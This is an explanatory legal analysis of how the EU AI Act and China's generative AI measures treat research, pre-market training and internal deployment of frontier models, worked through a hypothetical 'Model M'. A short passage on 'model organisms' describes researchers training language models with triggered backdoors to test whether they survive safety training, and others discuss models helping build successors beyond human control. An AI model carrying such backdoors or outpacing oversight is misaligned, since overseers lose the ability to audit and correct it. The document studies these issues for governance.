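# Research and pre-market exemptions in EU and Chinese AI law, and whether authorities can halt training or internal use

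## What a halt would stop, and when each law starts to apply

The European Union and China both have binding rules on artificial intelligence, and both mainly cover what reaches a market or the public. The EU's rules are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a single law for all sectors. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's first provisions have applied since February 2025, its duties on general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine the companies behind those models since August 2026. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many other products.

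China has no comparable single statute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes narrower rules for particular technologies. It notes that the National People's Congress put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft has appeared. The Chinese rules closest to the EU's duties on models are the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023.

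Companies build, test and use their most capable models for months before anyone outside sees them. If an authority concludes during those months that a model is too dangerous to continue with, whether it can make the developer stop depends on which activity it wants to stop, what kind of legal power it has, and whether the law applies yet.

### From pre-training to internal use

Pre-training is the long first training run. A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and the run adjusts them until the network predicts an enormous body of text, often with images and code, well. This can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. The size of the run is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk"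 if its training takes more than 10^25 of these operations, a threshold that the European Commission may update.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into something people can use. Staff train it on examples of good answers, reward the responses they prefer and teach it to refuse some requests. The model also attempts programming or mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

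Internal use, which researchers also call internal deployment, is use only inside the organisation that developed the model. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, that it can be temporary or permanent. It can range from help in the legal department to research projects that the model runs largely alone. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, so training and internal use can overlap. The researchers whom Pistillo cites worry most about a model that helps to design and train its successors, because they fear that capabilities would then grow faster than people could understand, audit or control.

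### Three halts

An authority might want to stop a training run, stop the developer's own use of a model, or stop its release. In public debate, the word "pause" tends to cover all three, though each can happen without the other two.

An order to halt a training run would prevent the next version of the weights from being produced, but it would not affect saved checkpoints, and staff could keep using the latest one. An order to halt internal use would stop engineers and automated processes from using the model, but training could continue. Training and use are hard to separate in post-training, because a model that writes and runs code to learn from the result is being trained and used at the same time.

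An order against release would keep the model from customers but change nothing inside the company. It would remove most of the risk of a chatbot giving the public instructions for a weapon. It would do much less about a model that thieves could copy from the developer's servers, or one that is already helping to build its successor, because those risks exist even if the developer never releases the model.

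The EU Act has two terms for stopping an AI system, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. "Withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. "Recall" means getting a system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act defines both terms for AI systems, not models. Both definitions concern systems that have left their maker or are leaving it, so neither describes an unfinished training run.

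### Duties, information and orders to stop

The Interim Measures contain three relevant kinds of legal tool: a duty on developers, a power to obtain information, and a power to order a stop. Article 7 requires companies that provide generative AI services to use data and foundation models from lawful sources when they pre-train. Article 19 requires those companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Where no other statute sets the penalty, Article 21 directs the authorities to order a company to suspend the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

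A demanding duty can lead a careful developer to pause voluntarily. But if the developer believes it is complying, an authority that can only enforce that duty has to investigate and then punish, while the training run or internal use continues. A power to obtain information shortens the investigation but does not stop the activity. An order to stop applies only to the activity it covers, and the one in Article 21 concerns the provision of services.

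Press accounts often blur these tools. When the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, summarized them as evaluating models before release, restricting access and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Evaluation obtains information, restricting access is an order to stop that applies to the market, and a fine punishes a breach after the fact. None of these is an order against a training run or a company's own use of a model. The "before release" wording is the journalist's, so it cannot settle when the power to evaluate begins.

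### The EU Act and the market

The EU Act is a product safety law, like those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Its preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 9*, calls for rules consistent with the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for marketing products and inspecting them once they are on sale. Laws of this type require manufacturers to show that a product is safe before it goes on sale, and give inspectors powers over goods already on the market. A prototype still being tested has no buyer to protect, so product law barely regulates it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) even traces the legal meaning of the Act's key terms to the 2008 framework decision rather than to the Act itself.

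Two of those terms decide when the Act starts to apply.

- **Placing on the market** is the first time that someone makes an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, so a free chatbot counts.
- **Putting into service** is the supply of an AI system for its intended purpose, either directly to a "deployer" for first use or for own use in the Union. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.

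An amendment of July 2026 left the market definitions as they were, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

The second definition mentions only systems. A model is the trained network. A system, such as a coding assistant, combines a model with parts like an interface and tools to turn inputs into outputs. The Act's scope article (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers those who market systems or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it lists only those who market them. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, likewise reads the Commission's guidelines as applying the duties once a model is first available on the Union market. It adds that the guidelines contain no significant explanation of the development phase, although the Commission had said that the AI Office would clarify it.

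The AI Act's basis in product law complicates its treatment of a company's own use of AI. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, sets out the general principle that a company does not place a product on the market by making it for its own use, unless the law in question covers own use. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), guidance for makers of nonwoven fabrics, reproduces the rule, and Cooley's *EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) confirms that the 2022 edition kept it. The AI Act covers own use through its definition of putting into service, which applies to systems rather than models. A developer that keeps a bare model on its servers may therefore be in a different legal position from one that gives its engineers an assistant running on the same weights. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers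 to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Act has no such provision, and Pistillo calls its coverage of internal deployment an open question. The Act also expressly excludes scientific research and pre-market development.

The authority on the EU side is the AI Office, which is a function of the Commission, and the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it supervises the providers of general-purpose models and the AI systems that a provider, or a company in the same group, builds on its own model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore supervise an in-house assistant that runs on the developer's own model, if the Act covers such an assistant.

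The AI Office is small and new to enforcement. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) or on 29 August according to Mondaq. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

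### The Chinese measures and the public

The Interim Measures grew out of the regulation of online content. They hold providers responsible as producers of online information, and they require services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms under earlier rules for internet recommendation services. Given that purpose, there is little reason to regulate a model that produces nothing for the public, and the scope article accordingly limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China.

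According to Legal 500, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the principal AI regulator, runs the filing and assessment procedures, and coordinates enforcement. The Library of Congress' *China* records that the CAC issued the measures with six other regulators, including the ministries responsible for science and technology and for public security. In April 2026, the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets included missing filings, poor governance of training data and unlabelled AI content.

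Companies have to complete the filing, and any assessment that applies, before they launch. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* describes a disagreement between two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy, Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan, over whether this procedure is mere registration or licensing in practice. The distinction matters for release because a regulator that can withhold a licence can prevent a launch without ordering the company to stop.

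Both laws define the companies they regulate by what those companies do at the end of the development process. In the EU, a "provider" develops a model or system and markets it or puts the system into service. In China, a provider is an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer services, including through a programming interface. On a plain reading, a company halfway through pre-training its first model is not yet a provider under either definition. Yet Article 7 of the Interim Measures regulates how providers pre-train. A company may therefore be held responsible at launch for choices it made months earlier, when nobody could have ordered it to change them.

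### Model M

In a hypothetical example, a developer pre-trains Model M in months 1 to 4, using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and post-trains it in months 5 and 6. The developer's engineers use M from month 6, starting before post-training ends. In month 9, the developer either releases M to the public or decides never to release it.

In the European version, the developer has its headquarters and data centres outside the EU, but some of its engineers work in an EU office. Pistillo gives access by staff in the EU as an example of internal use in the Union, but warns that the meaning of "in the Union" in the definition of putting into service is still unclear. In the Chinese version, the company, the data centre and the engineers are all in mainland China.

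| Stage | Developer with EU staff | Developer in China |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–4: pre-training | M is on no market and nobody uses it. Can the Commission ask about the run, or order the developer to stop it? Does a plan to release M in month 9 change the answer? | M serves no public. Can the CAC, or any other authority, inspect the run or stop it? |
| Months 5–6: post-training | Working snapshots of M now exist. Does testing them still count as development? | Do the rules on training data and data labelling bind a company that has not launched anything? |
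| From month 6: internal use | Has the developer put a system into service for own use? If so, who can order it to switch the system off? | Does work by the company's own engineers stay outside the Interim Measures, and does another law reach it? |
| Month 9: release | Can the Commission prevent the release, or act only once M is on the market? | Can the CAC hold up the launch through filing and assessment? |
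| No release | Does any duty on general-purpose models ever attach to M? | Does any authority have a reason to learn that M exists? |

How the engineers use M from month 6 may matter as much as where they work. They might use it only for experiments on M's successor, which looks like research, or to run a product that the company already sells. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models mentions models used in "internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Most engineers in such a company would do some of both, often on the same day.

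In the Chinese version, the company might instead release M in month 9 only to customers abroad. M would then be a commercial product with paying users, but the Interim Measures would still not apply, because they apply only once the public in mainland China has access.

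## What the EU exclusions for research and development cover

The EU Act excludes much of what a developer does before anyone uses its model, and a little of what happens afterwards. Article 2 contains two research exclusions, one for work on a model or system before its first use or sale (Article 2(8)) and one for finished models and systems that serve only scientific research (Article 2(6)). The definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63) contains a further exception. The July 2026 amendment changed several other paragraphs of Article 2 but left 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

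### Unfinished work and finished research tools

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or ..." on a system or model before the developer markets it or puts it into service. This exclusion applies even if the developer plans to sell the system or model, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Developers must still follow other EU law, so data protection rules, for example, apply to a training run that is excluded from the AI Act.

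Under Recital 25, the part of the preamble that explains both exclusions, a developer must comply with the AI Act once it markets a system or puts it into service, even if the system came from excluded research.

The exclusion in Article 2(6) can apply for a system's whole life. It covers systems and models, together with their output, that are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of scientific research and development. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions to contemporary AI* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university system that analyses images of cancers in a laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes the work while the university is building the system. Once researchers start using the finished system, Article 2(8) no longer applies, but Article 2(6) does. If a hospital's research unit built a similar system and used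 it in routine diagnosis, neither exclusion would apply.

Article 2(6) requires a scientific purpose both when the developer builds the system and when somebody starts using it. A university that buys a company's lung cancer tool and uses it only for research cannot rely on the exclusion, because the company built the tool to diagnose patients. Meszaros and colleagues are less sure about a developer who builds a system to screen patients but then decides to use it only for research. Read literally, the exclusion does not apply, but they think that result is illogical. They also ask whether a system built purely for research loses the exclusion retroactively if somebody later finds a commercial use for it.

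A developer of general-purpose models would usually not meet the requirement that a model be "specifically developed" for science. A model trained for sale does not meet that requirement, even if the developer later decides to keep it in-house for scientific experiments.

Researchers might also lose the exclusion by publishing code or trained models, since a free download can count as supply on the market. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market. Machine learning researchers routinely upload code and trained models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and large conferences encourage them to. Meszaros and colleagues treat a system marketed solely for research as exempt, which is more favourable to researchers than the wording of Article 2(6).

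Wernick and Meding also argue that neither exclusion protects research on practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, because the bans cover using a system as well as selling it. On their view, even in-house research could be unlawful. The Act's text gives this argument limited support, because both exclusions state that "this Regulation" does not apply, and the bans are part of the Regulation.

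### Testing in real-world conditions

The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. A typical case in medicine would be a hospital trying out a diagnostic system for six months with its patients' consent and the authorities' approval. Meszaros and colleagues observe that the Act does not define "real-world conditions" itself, so developers have to infer from the procedures which settings count as outside the laboratory.

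They test the boundary with the example of a device in a hospital room that records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to the developer's laboratory, where a model makes predictions that no doctor sees. If the developer designed the system to support diagnosis, this may still be testing for its intended purpose, and the exclusion would not apply. If the device only checks the hardware or the data connection, the work probably remains development. They also list ways a developer might try to disguise real-world tests, such as feeding small amounts of live data into a supposed simulation, or submitting one part of a system for approval and keeping the rest in the laboratory. They doubt that these would succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the EU wherever the provider is.

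The line between testing inside and outside the laboratory is hard to draw for a coding model. Scoring it on a fixed set of programming problems, on the developer's own servers, is laboratory testing. Letting it repair the live code of a product that customers depend on looks much more like testing it for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The developer could argue that this is ordinary use, not a test, but ordinary use also ends the Article 2(8) exclusion if it amounts to putting the system into service.

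However, losing the exclusion may have little effect on the developer. According to Wernick and Meding, the special conditions for real-world testing apply to high-risk systems, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment, policing and medical devices. These conditions require a testing plan or a place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which authorities supervise experiments. An assistant that writes software does not obviously fall into the high-risk category.

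### The exception for general-purpose models

Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The duties on general-purpose AI models therefore do not apply to them, whatever their capabilities.

Recital 97 repeats the exception but adds that the use before marketing must be for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The difference matters when staff experiment on an unreleased model and also use it to answer customers' emails. Under the article alone, the exception arguably covers the model until the company markets it, but if the recital's condition applies, the emails are enough to defeat the exception. Recitals are not binding, but Pistillo cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that they may "cast light on the interpretation" of a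 rule, so the condition could still influence a court.

Wernick and Meding go further and suggest that general-purpose models have only their own exceptions, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" without mentioning general-purpose ones. This reading seems strained, since Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model. If they are right, scientists working with general-purpose models would lose the Article 2(6) exclusion and would have to rely mainly on Recital 109, which exempts people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties on providers. Pistillo notes that this wording is looser than that of Article 2(6), which requires the model to be both developed and used for science. Pistillo also notes that under EU case law a recital cannot override an article.

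### How the exclusions entered the Act

The Commission first proposed the Act in 2021. According to Wernick and Meding, nobody reviewed the Act's likely effect on academic research, and critics, including Nathalie Smuha and colleagues in their 2021 response to the proposal, attacked the early drafts for having no research exemptions. Lawmakers added the exclusions during later negotiations, probably in some form by 2023, when Liane Colonna published an article whose title asks whether the research exemption is "a mechanism for regulatory arbitrage".

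The Act justifies the exclusions by freedom of science, a right under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and by the aim of not undermining research and development. The second reason explains why Article 2(8) protects companies as well as universities. The article lets both experiment fairly freely as long as the eventual product complies, although Wernick and Meding expect a prudent company to plan for compliance during development.

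Critics disagree about whether the research exemption is too narrow or too generous. Kostov (2026) finds it remarkable that an exemption can exclude scientific research from the AI Act completely and still seem to protect scientific freedom too little. The problem is the phrase "sole purpose", which separates pure science from research aimed at a product. Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, which Pistillo cites, compares the exemption with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the GDPR's preamble, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Much of a commercial AI laboratory's work would fit that reading, but the words "sole purpose" make it hard to apply the same reading to the AI Act.

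Wernick and Meding also consider the objection that their worry is exaggerated, because publishing research is not a commercial activity and product law concerns the output of industry. They reply that commercial activity in EU product law can include the work of some non-profit bodies, and that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as regulating products. They want lawmakers or the Commission to confirm that researchers may publish.

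The opposite concern is that companies will call commercial work research. Meszaros and colleagues trace this risk to the lack of a common definition of scientific research in EU law and to how research is now funded. Some public funders require universities to work with companies before a project has any foreseeable application. Even honest investigators may be unable to predict whether their work will stay scientific, and dishonest ones can deliberately misuse the exclusion. The problem is greatest inside large technology companies, whose research units often do the same kind of work as universities. According to Wernick and Meding, commentators accept that a unit such as Google Health could sometimes rely on the scientific exclusion.

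Organisations affected by the Act have asked the Commission for more detail on the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission portal. The portal also lists guidance planned for 2026 on high-risk systems and the reporting of serious incidents. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* identifies Articles 2(6) and 2(8) as the provisions the requests concern, with particular interest in pre-clinical research and product development. For companies that train large models, the harder question is what makes their research scientific.

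### Scientific and product-oriented research

Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which Article 2(8) excludes only temporarily. The recital adds that any AI system used to conduct research remains subject to the Act unless it is built and used solely for science.

The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo therefore turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some of its obligations. REACH defines scientific research and development as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. According to guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, this work takes place at laboratory scale, with measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as allowing only qualified people access to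 the substance and collecting the waste. Product and process orientated research covers scientific work related to developing a product or further developing a substance. The agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant and investigating what a substance could be used for.

Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, scale and purpose. Under these tests, scientific research on AI would be small in scale, take place in controlled conditions and not aim at a product. Research meant to improve or scale up a model's capabilities, a company's AI products or its training pipeline would be product-oriented.

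He raises objections to both tests himself. The objection to a test of scale is that some scientific projects are very large. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN was not built to develop a product, yet one of its teams announced the Higgs boson in a paper with around 3,000 authors. Advanced AI systems might one day support projects of that size, and the EU has reason to welcome them because strengthening its scientific base is one of its treaty objectives. The GDPR's description of scientific research does not mention scale either. But if purpose is the only test, it becomes hard to separate science from product development, because general knowledge often turns out to have practical uses. A model might devise and test a new learning method that the company then adopts for its next generation of products, and whether that work counts as science or product development may depend on when it is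 assessed.

The analogy is most useful for purpose, where Recital 25 already supports the same reading. It is less useful for scale. REACH can set a numerical limit because a larger quantity of a chemical generally means more exposure. Article 2(6) has no numerical limit, and the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk does not measure whether research is scientific.

Controlled conditions might be easier to apply to AI than tonnage. Pistillo suggests that these conditions may explain why the law regulates scientific research more lightly, since an accident in a controlled experiment does less damage. For a model, the equivalent might be restricted access and isolation from the internet. But Article 2(6) does not expressly require either, so on its wording the Act would not cover a model built and used purely for science, even if the laboratory were careless.

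### Four kinds of model

**A model trained to study deception.** Safety researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a flaw in order to study it. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, whose work Pistillo cites, trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and then tested whether the behaviours persisted through safety training. Article 2(8) would exclude the training of such a model, and Article 2(6) would probably exclude its later use, because the experiment is contained and the model is used for nothing else.

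If the researchers start from a commercial model, which has purposes besides science, they would have to treat the altered copy as a separate model, developed specifically for the experiment, to keep the exclusion. They could also lose it by publishing the weights, if Wernick and Meding are right, or by using the deceptive model to improve monitoring software that the company sells.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. For one such study, OpenAI trained small models with an architecture similar to GPT-2, which is now largely outdated, and forced most of their weights to zero to make the remaining computations easier to follow. These models pass both of Pistillo's tests.

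A harder case is an automated research assistant that does only interpretability work but runs on a company's main commercial model, which was not built for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that the word "or" could let one qualify without the other, so the assistant could be outside the Act while the model remained subject to whatever duties already applied to it. He acknowledges that another chapter of the same legal commentary takes a different view.

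Developers use reinforcement-learning pipelines, which consist of tasks and graders, in post-training. Pistillo classes a pipeline that patches weaknesses in current AI systems as product-oriented, and does the same for methods of getting more work out of the company's chips. The developer therefore cannot use Article 2(6) and has to rely on Article 2(8).

That exclusion covers a pipeline that trains an unreleased model. But if the pipeline repairs a model already on the market, the work does not come before marketing, so on a literal reading the exclusion does not apply. The developer could reply that each repaired version is a new, unreleased model. Article 2(8) has no rule for when a new version counts as a new model, so a company that updates its models every few weeks could argue that it is always in development.

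A company might use an unreleased model to write training code, choose experiments and propose changes to the architecture of its next model, and call this scientific research. It could plausibly argue this under the GDPR's broad description, but the argument would be harder to make under the AI Act. The purpose is to make a more capable model, which is product-oriented on Pistillo's test, and under Recital 25 other systems used for research stay within the Act. Pistillo also allows that "scientific research and development" may refer to scientific projects more generally, and not to AI research.

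Article 2(8) excludes work on the successor model, which nobody is using yet. It no longer excludes the model designing the successor if the company's use of that model counts as putting a system into service. Whether such use counts is disputed.

The exception in Article 3(63) gives the company a better argument. It covers models "used for research" before marketing, and a model that designs its successor is used for research and development. The drafters may have been thinking only of prototypes that people do research on, not models that do research themselves, but the wording permits both readings. If the broader reading prevails, using an unreleased model to develop its successor, the use that most worries safety researchers, could keep the model out of the general-purpose category. The "sole purpose" condition in Recital 97 would not prevent this, because such a model might have no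 other purpose.

### Model M's first six months

Article 2(6) does not apply to Model M's pre-training in months 1 to 4, because the developer is building a general-purpose model that it expects to release commercially. On a plain reading, Article 2(8) does apply. It covers "any" development activity, and it would be odd if that did not include the training run that creates the model. Planning the architecture, choosing the data and post-training in month 5 would be excluded for the same reason.

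The plain reading is not settled law. Pistillo divides the work before deployment into experiments and planning, pre-training, and post-training, and concludes that Article 2(8) could exclude all three stages or only some. His summary gives only experiments and planning as an example of excluded work. The duties on models with systemic risk also give some support to a narrower reading, because they cover development before the model reaches the market. If Article 2(8) excluded all training, it would be hard to see the purpose of those duties. But they may apply only in retrospect, to the training of a model that the developer eventually markets, which would leave the exclusion intact while the run is in progress.

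If the engineers' use of M from month 6 puts a system into service in the Union, Article 2(8) stops covering that system. The next snapshot, still in training on the same servers, could remain in development because nobody has used it yet. On that reading, an authority could apply the Act's rules on systems to the engineers' assistant but not to the training run that is producing its replacement.

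## Whether a developer's own use of a model counts under the EU Act

The developer's engineers start using Model M in month 6, before the developer has supplied it to anyone outside the company. The AI Act could apply from that month if their use puts a system into service in the Union or counts as placing M itself on the market. The Act would then cover M three months before its planned release, even if that release never happens. Otherwise, M stays outside the Act until a customer gets access.

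The most capable models are often internal ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, estimated in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones, a figure that Pistillo cites. On that estimate, an authority whose rules apply only from release would see each new level of capability about two months late, and would never see a model that the developer kept for internal use.

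Developers also use such models to improve their own AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. The company said AlphaEvolve had made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of those Gemini models. Recital 110 of the Act mentions the risk of models training other models, so lawmakers knew this could happen, but they did not state clearly whether the Act covers a developer's own use.

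Pistillo makes a case that a developer's own use of a model counts under the Act, but calls the question open. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the same analysis, so it is not independent support. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, says that many of the law's most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

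### Putting a system into service for own use

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever those providers are based. A Californian developer can therefore be a provider under the Act.

The Act's definition of "putting into service" covers supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act does not define supply, and in ordinary language people do not supply things to themselves. Pistillo turns to other product laws, including the EU's 2017 medical devices regulation, which define making a product available as supplying it. He argues that a developer supplies a system for own use when it makes the system available to its own staff. The wording supports him, because supply "for own use" would make no sense if supply always required a second party.

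The words "intended purpose" are harder to apply. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Pistillo infers that a developer who means to use a system internally has made internal use its intended purpose. But an in-house tool has no sales materials and may not have instructions either. A developer could argue that its engineers were only testing an unfinished system, and Article 2(8) excludes testing.

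It could be hard to tell when testing ends. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic said its unreleased snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 were for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and uptake among staff grew as training went on. Evaluation sounds like testing, but once engineers rely on a snapshot for their daily work, the developer can hardly claim that it has no purpose yet. Under the Blue Guide, the decisive moment is the first use in the Union by the end user for the intended purpose. The guide sets no minimum number of users, so one engineer doing ordinary work might be enough.

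The definition of an AI system is no obstacle, because it does not depend on whether a customer or an employee types the input.

This part of the argument is strong because the Act expressly mentions own use. However, applying the Act only to the system would achieve little. The European Commission states in its FAQ that systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories "remain unregulated". When drafting its proposal for the Act, it estimated that these would make up 85% of systems. An in-house coding agent would have to respect the bans on harmful manipulation, and some transparency rules might apply to it. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk fall on providers of models, so an authority worried about what M can do needs the Act to cover M as well as the assistant built on it.

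### Treating the model as placed on the market

Two further premises connect the system to the model. The first, a factual one, is that developers normally use a model by building it into a system. A model needs an interface to do useful work, and usually also needs access to code, computing power and tools. The European Commission likewise says that AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems because they usually have some form of interface.

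There are exceptions. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs use AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but Pistillo does not class it as a general-purpose model. An engineer might also run a model's bare weights from a short script to measure its performance. The developer could say that this involves no system, although even the script passes text in and out. The premise is hard to dispute for a coding assistant that staff use every day.

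The other premise is legal and comes from Recital 97, which covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system. Once the provider makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties on models apply in addition to those on systems. So if the engineers' use puts an assistant into service in the Union, M counts as placed on the market, even though no customer has seen it.

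The main difficulty for this argument is the text of Article 2(1)(a), which covers systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but models only when they are placed on the market. The definition of a provider makes the same distinction. On a plain reading, using a model only in-house does not bring it within the Act. Pistillo speculates that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting models into service because they expected Recital 97 to cover it. That would be an odd way to draft a scope article, since recitals are not binding.

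Pistillo rejects the loose wording of Recital 109 on scientific research by relying on the rule that a recital cannot override an article. A developer could use the same rule to challenge his use of Recital 97. His best answer is that Recital 109 would relax the conditions that Article 2(6) sets, whereas Recital 97 explains what the article means by placing a model on the market.

Whether that answer works depends on whether the company supplies the system to others. If it sells a chatbot, customers can use the model inside it, and Recital 97 only confirms that the company has placed both on the market. If only the company's engineers use the chatbot, no customer gets either, and calling the model "placed on the market" stretches the term a long way. A court could follow both texts by applying the recital only where the provider supplies the system to somebody else. The recital's reference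 to putting into service would still have a meaning, because that term also covers supply to an outside deployer for first use.

The argument is circular because Article 3(63) excludes a model from the definition of a general-purpose model while its developer uses it for research before placing it on the market. If M falls within that exception, Recital 97 may not apply to it, because the recital concerns providers of general-purpose models. But if Recital 97 does apply, M counts as placed on the market and the exception no longer covers it. The texts do not specify which rule applies first. The problem is smaller where staff also use M for ordinary business, because Recital 97 limits the research exception to models with no other purpose.

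Pistillo also argues from the Act's aims. If the Act excluded internal general-purpose models together with the systems built on them, it would still cover an in-house system running on a narrow, less capable model, but not one running on the model most likely to pose a systemic risk. That would be a strange result, but it follows only if excluding the model also excludes the system, which Article 2(1)(a) does not require. The Act could cover the assistant but not M, which would be less strange, though it would leave the greater risk uncovered. A legal commentary by Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt (2024), which Pistillo quotes, describes the duties on general-purpose models as a "light" version of those on systems. If so, the lighter treatment of models may be deliberate.

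Orrick's reading, that the duties begin once a model is first available on the Union market, fits the article more closely than Pistillo's. However, it leaves unclear what "available" means when a developer uses its own model.

### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains an exception for some internal use, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties on models "should in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. A single use that fails any of these conditions is enough to lose the exception.

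The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even where a model would otherwise count as placed on the market. So even if every step of Pistillo's argument is correct, M's developer could still have no duties, depending on what the engineers do with M. Yet the exception also supports his view of the Act, because lawmakers would not have needed to exempt harmless internal use if internal use could never trigger the duties on models. A developer could reply that lawmakers only wanted to remove doubt.

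The European Commission has effectively turned the exception into a positive rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight involve making it available on the Union market, for instance through a programming interface, a public repository, a cloud service, a web chatbot or an app store. The ninth is internal use that meets either of two conditions:

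- the internal processes are "essential for providing a product or service to third parties"; or
- they "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union".

The ninth example does not require the company to have built the model into a system. On the Commission's reading, a model on its own can therefore count as placed on the market because of how the company uses it, without relying on the definition of putting into service. The guidelines go further than Pistillo's main argument in this respect, but they are narrower in covering only internal use that meets one of the conditions. Pistillo cites the example to support a broad reading of marketing but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes the support look more general than the July 2025 text allows.

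The Commission's inference from the recital is open to challenge. The recital frees certain internal uses from duties, but this does not establish that all other internal uses place a model on the market. The Commission also tells readers to interpret the examples in its guidelines in line with the Blue Guide, which does not normally treat making a product for one's own use as placing it on the market. The Act's articles depart from that rule only for AI systems, not for models.

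Despite these doubts, the guidelines matter to developers now because the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, subject to an assessment of each case. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a developer that meets one of the two conditions and ignores the guidelines is relying on a court to disagree later with the Commission.

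In the first condition, "essential" describes the process, not the model, in both the recital and the guidelines. Keeping a paid chatbot running is essential for providing it, so using M to repair the chatbot's code would count even if the engineers could have managed without M. Using M to summarise contracts for the legal department or to plan office moves probably would not count.

Research on M's successor is the most important case and the hardest to classify. An AI company cannot keep selling competitive models without developing new ones, so a regulator could call the research essential to its business. But the condition refers to providing a product or service, and the company is not yet providing the successor. If research on any future product counted as essential, the exception would cover little at an AI developer. The wording therefore seems to favour the developer as long as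 the work concerns only an unreleased successor, but it favours the regulator once engineers use M to train updates for a model that customers already have.

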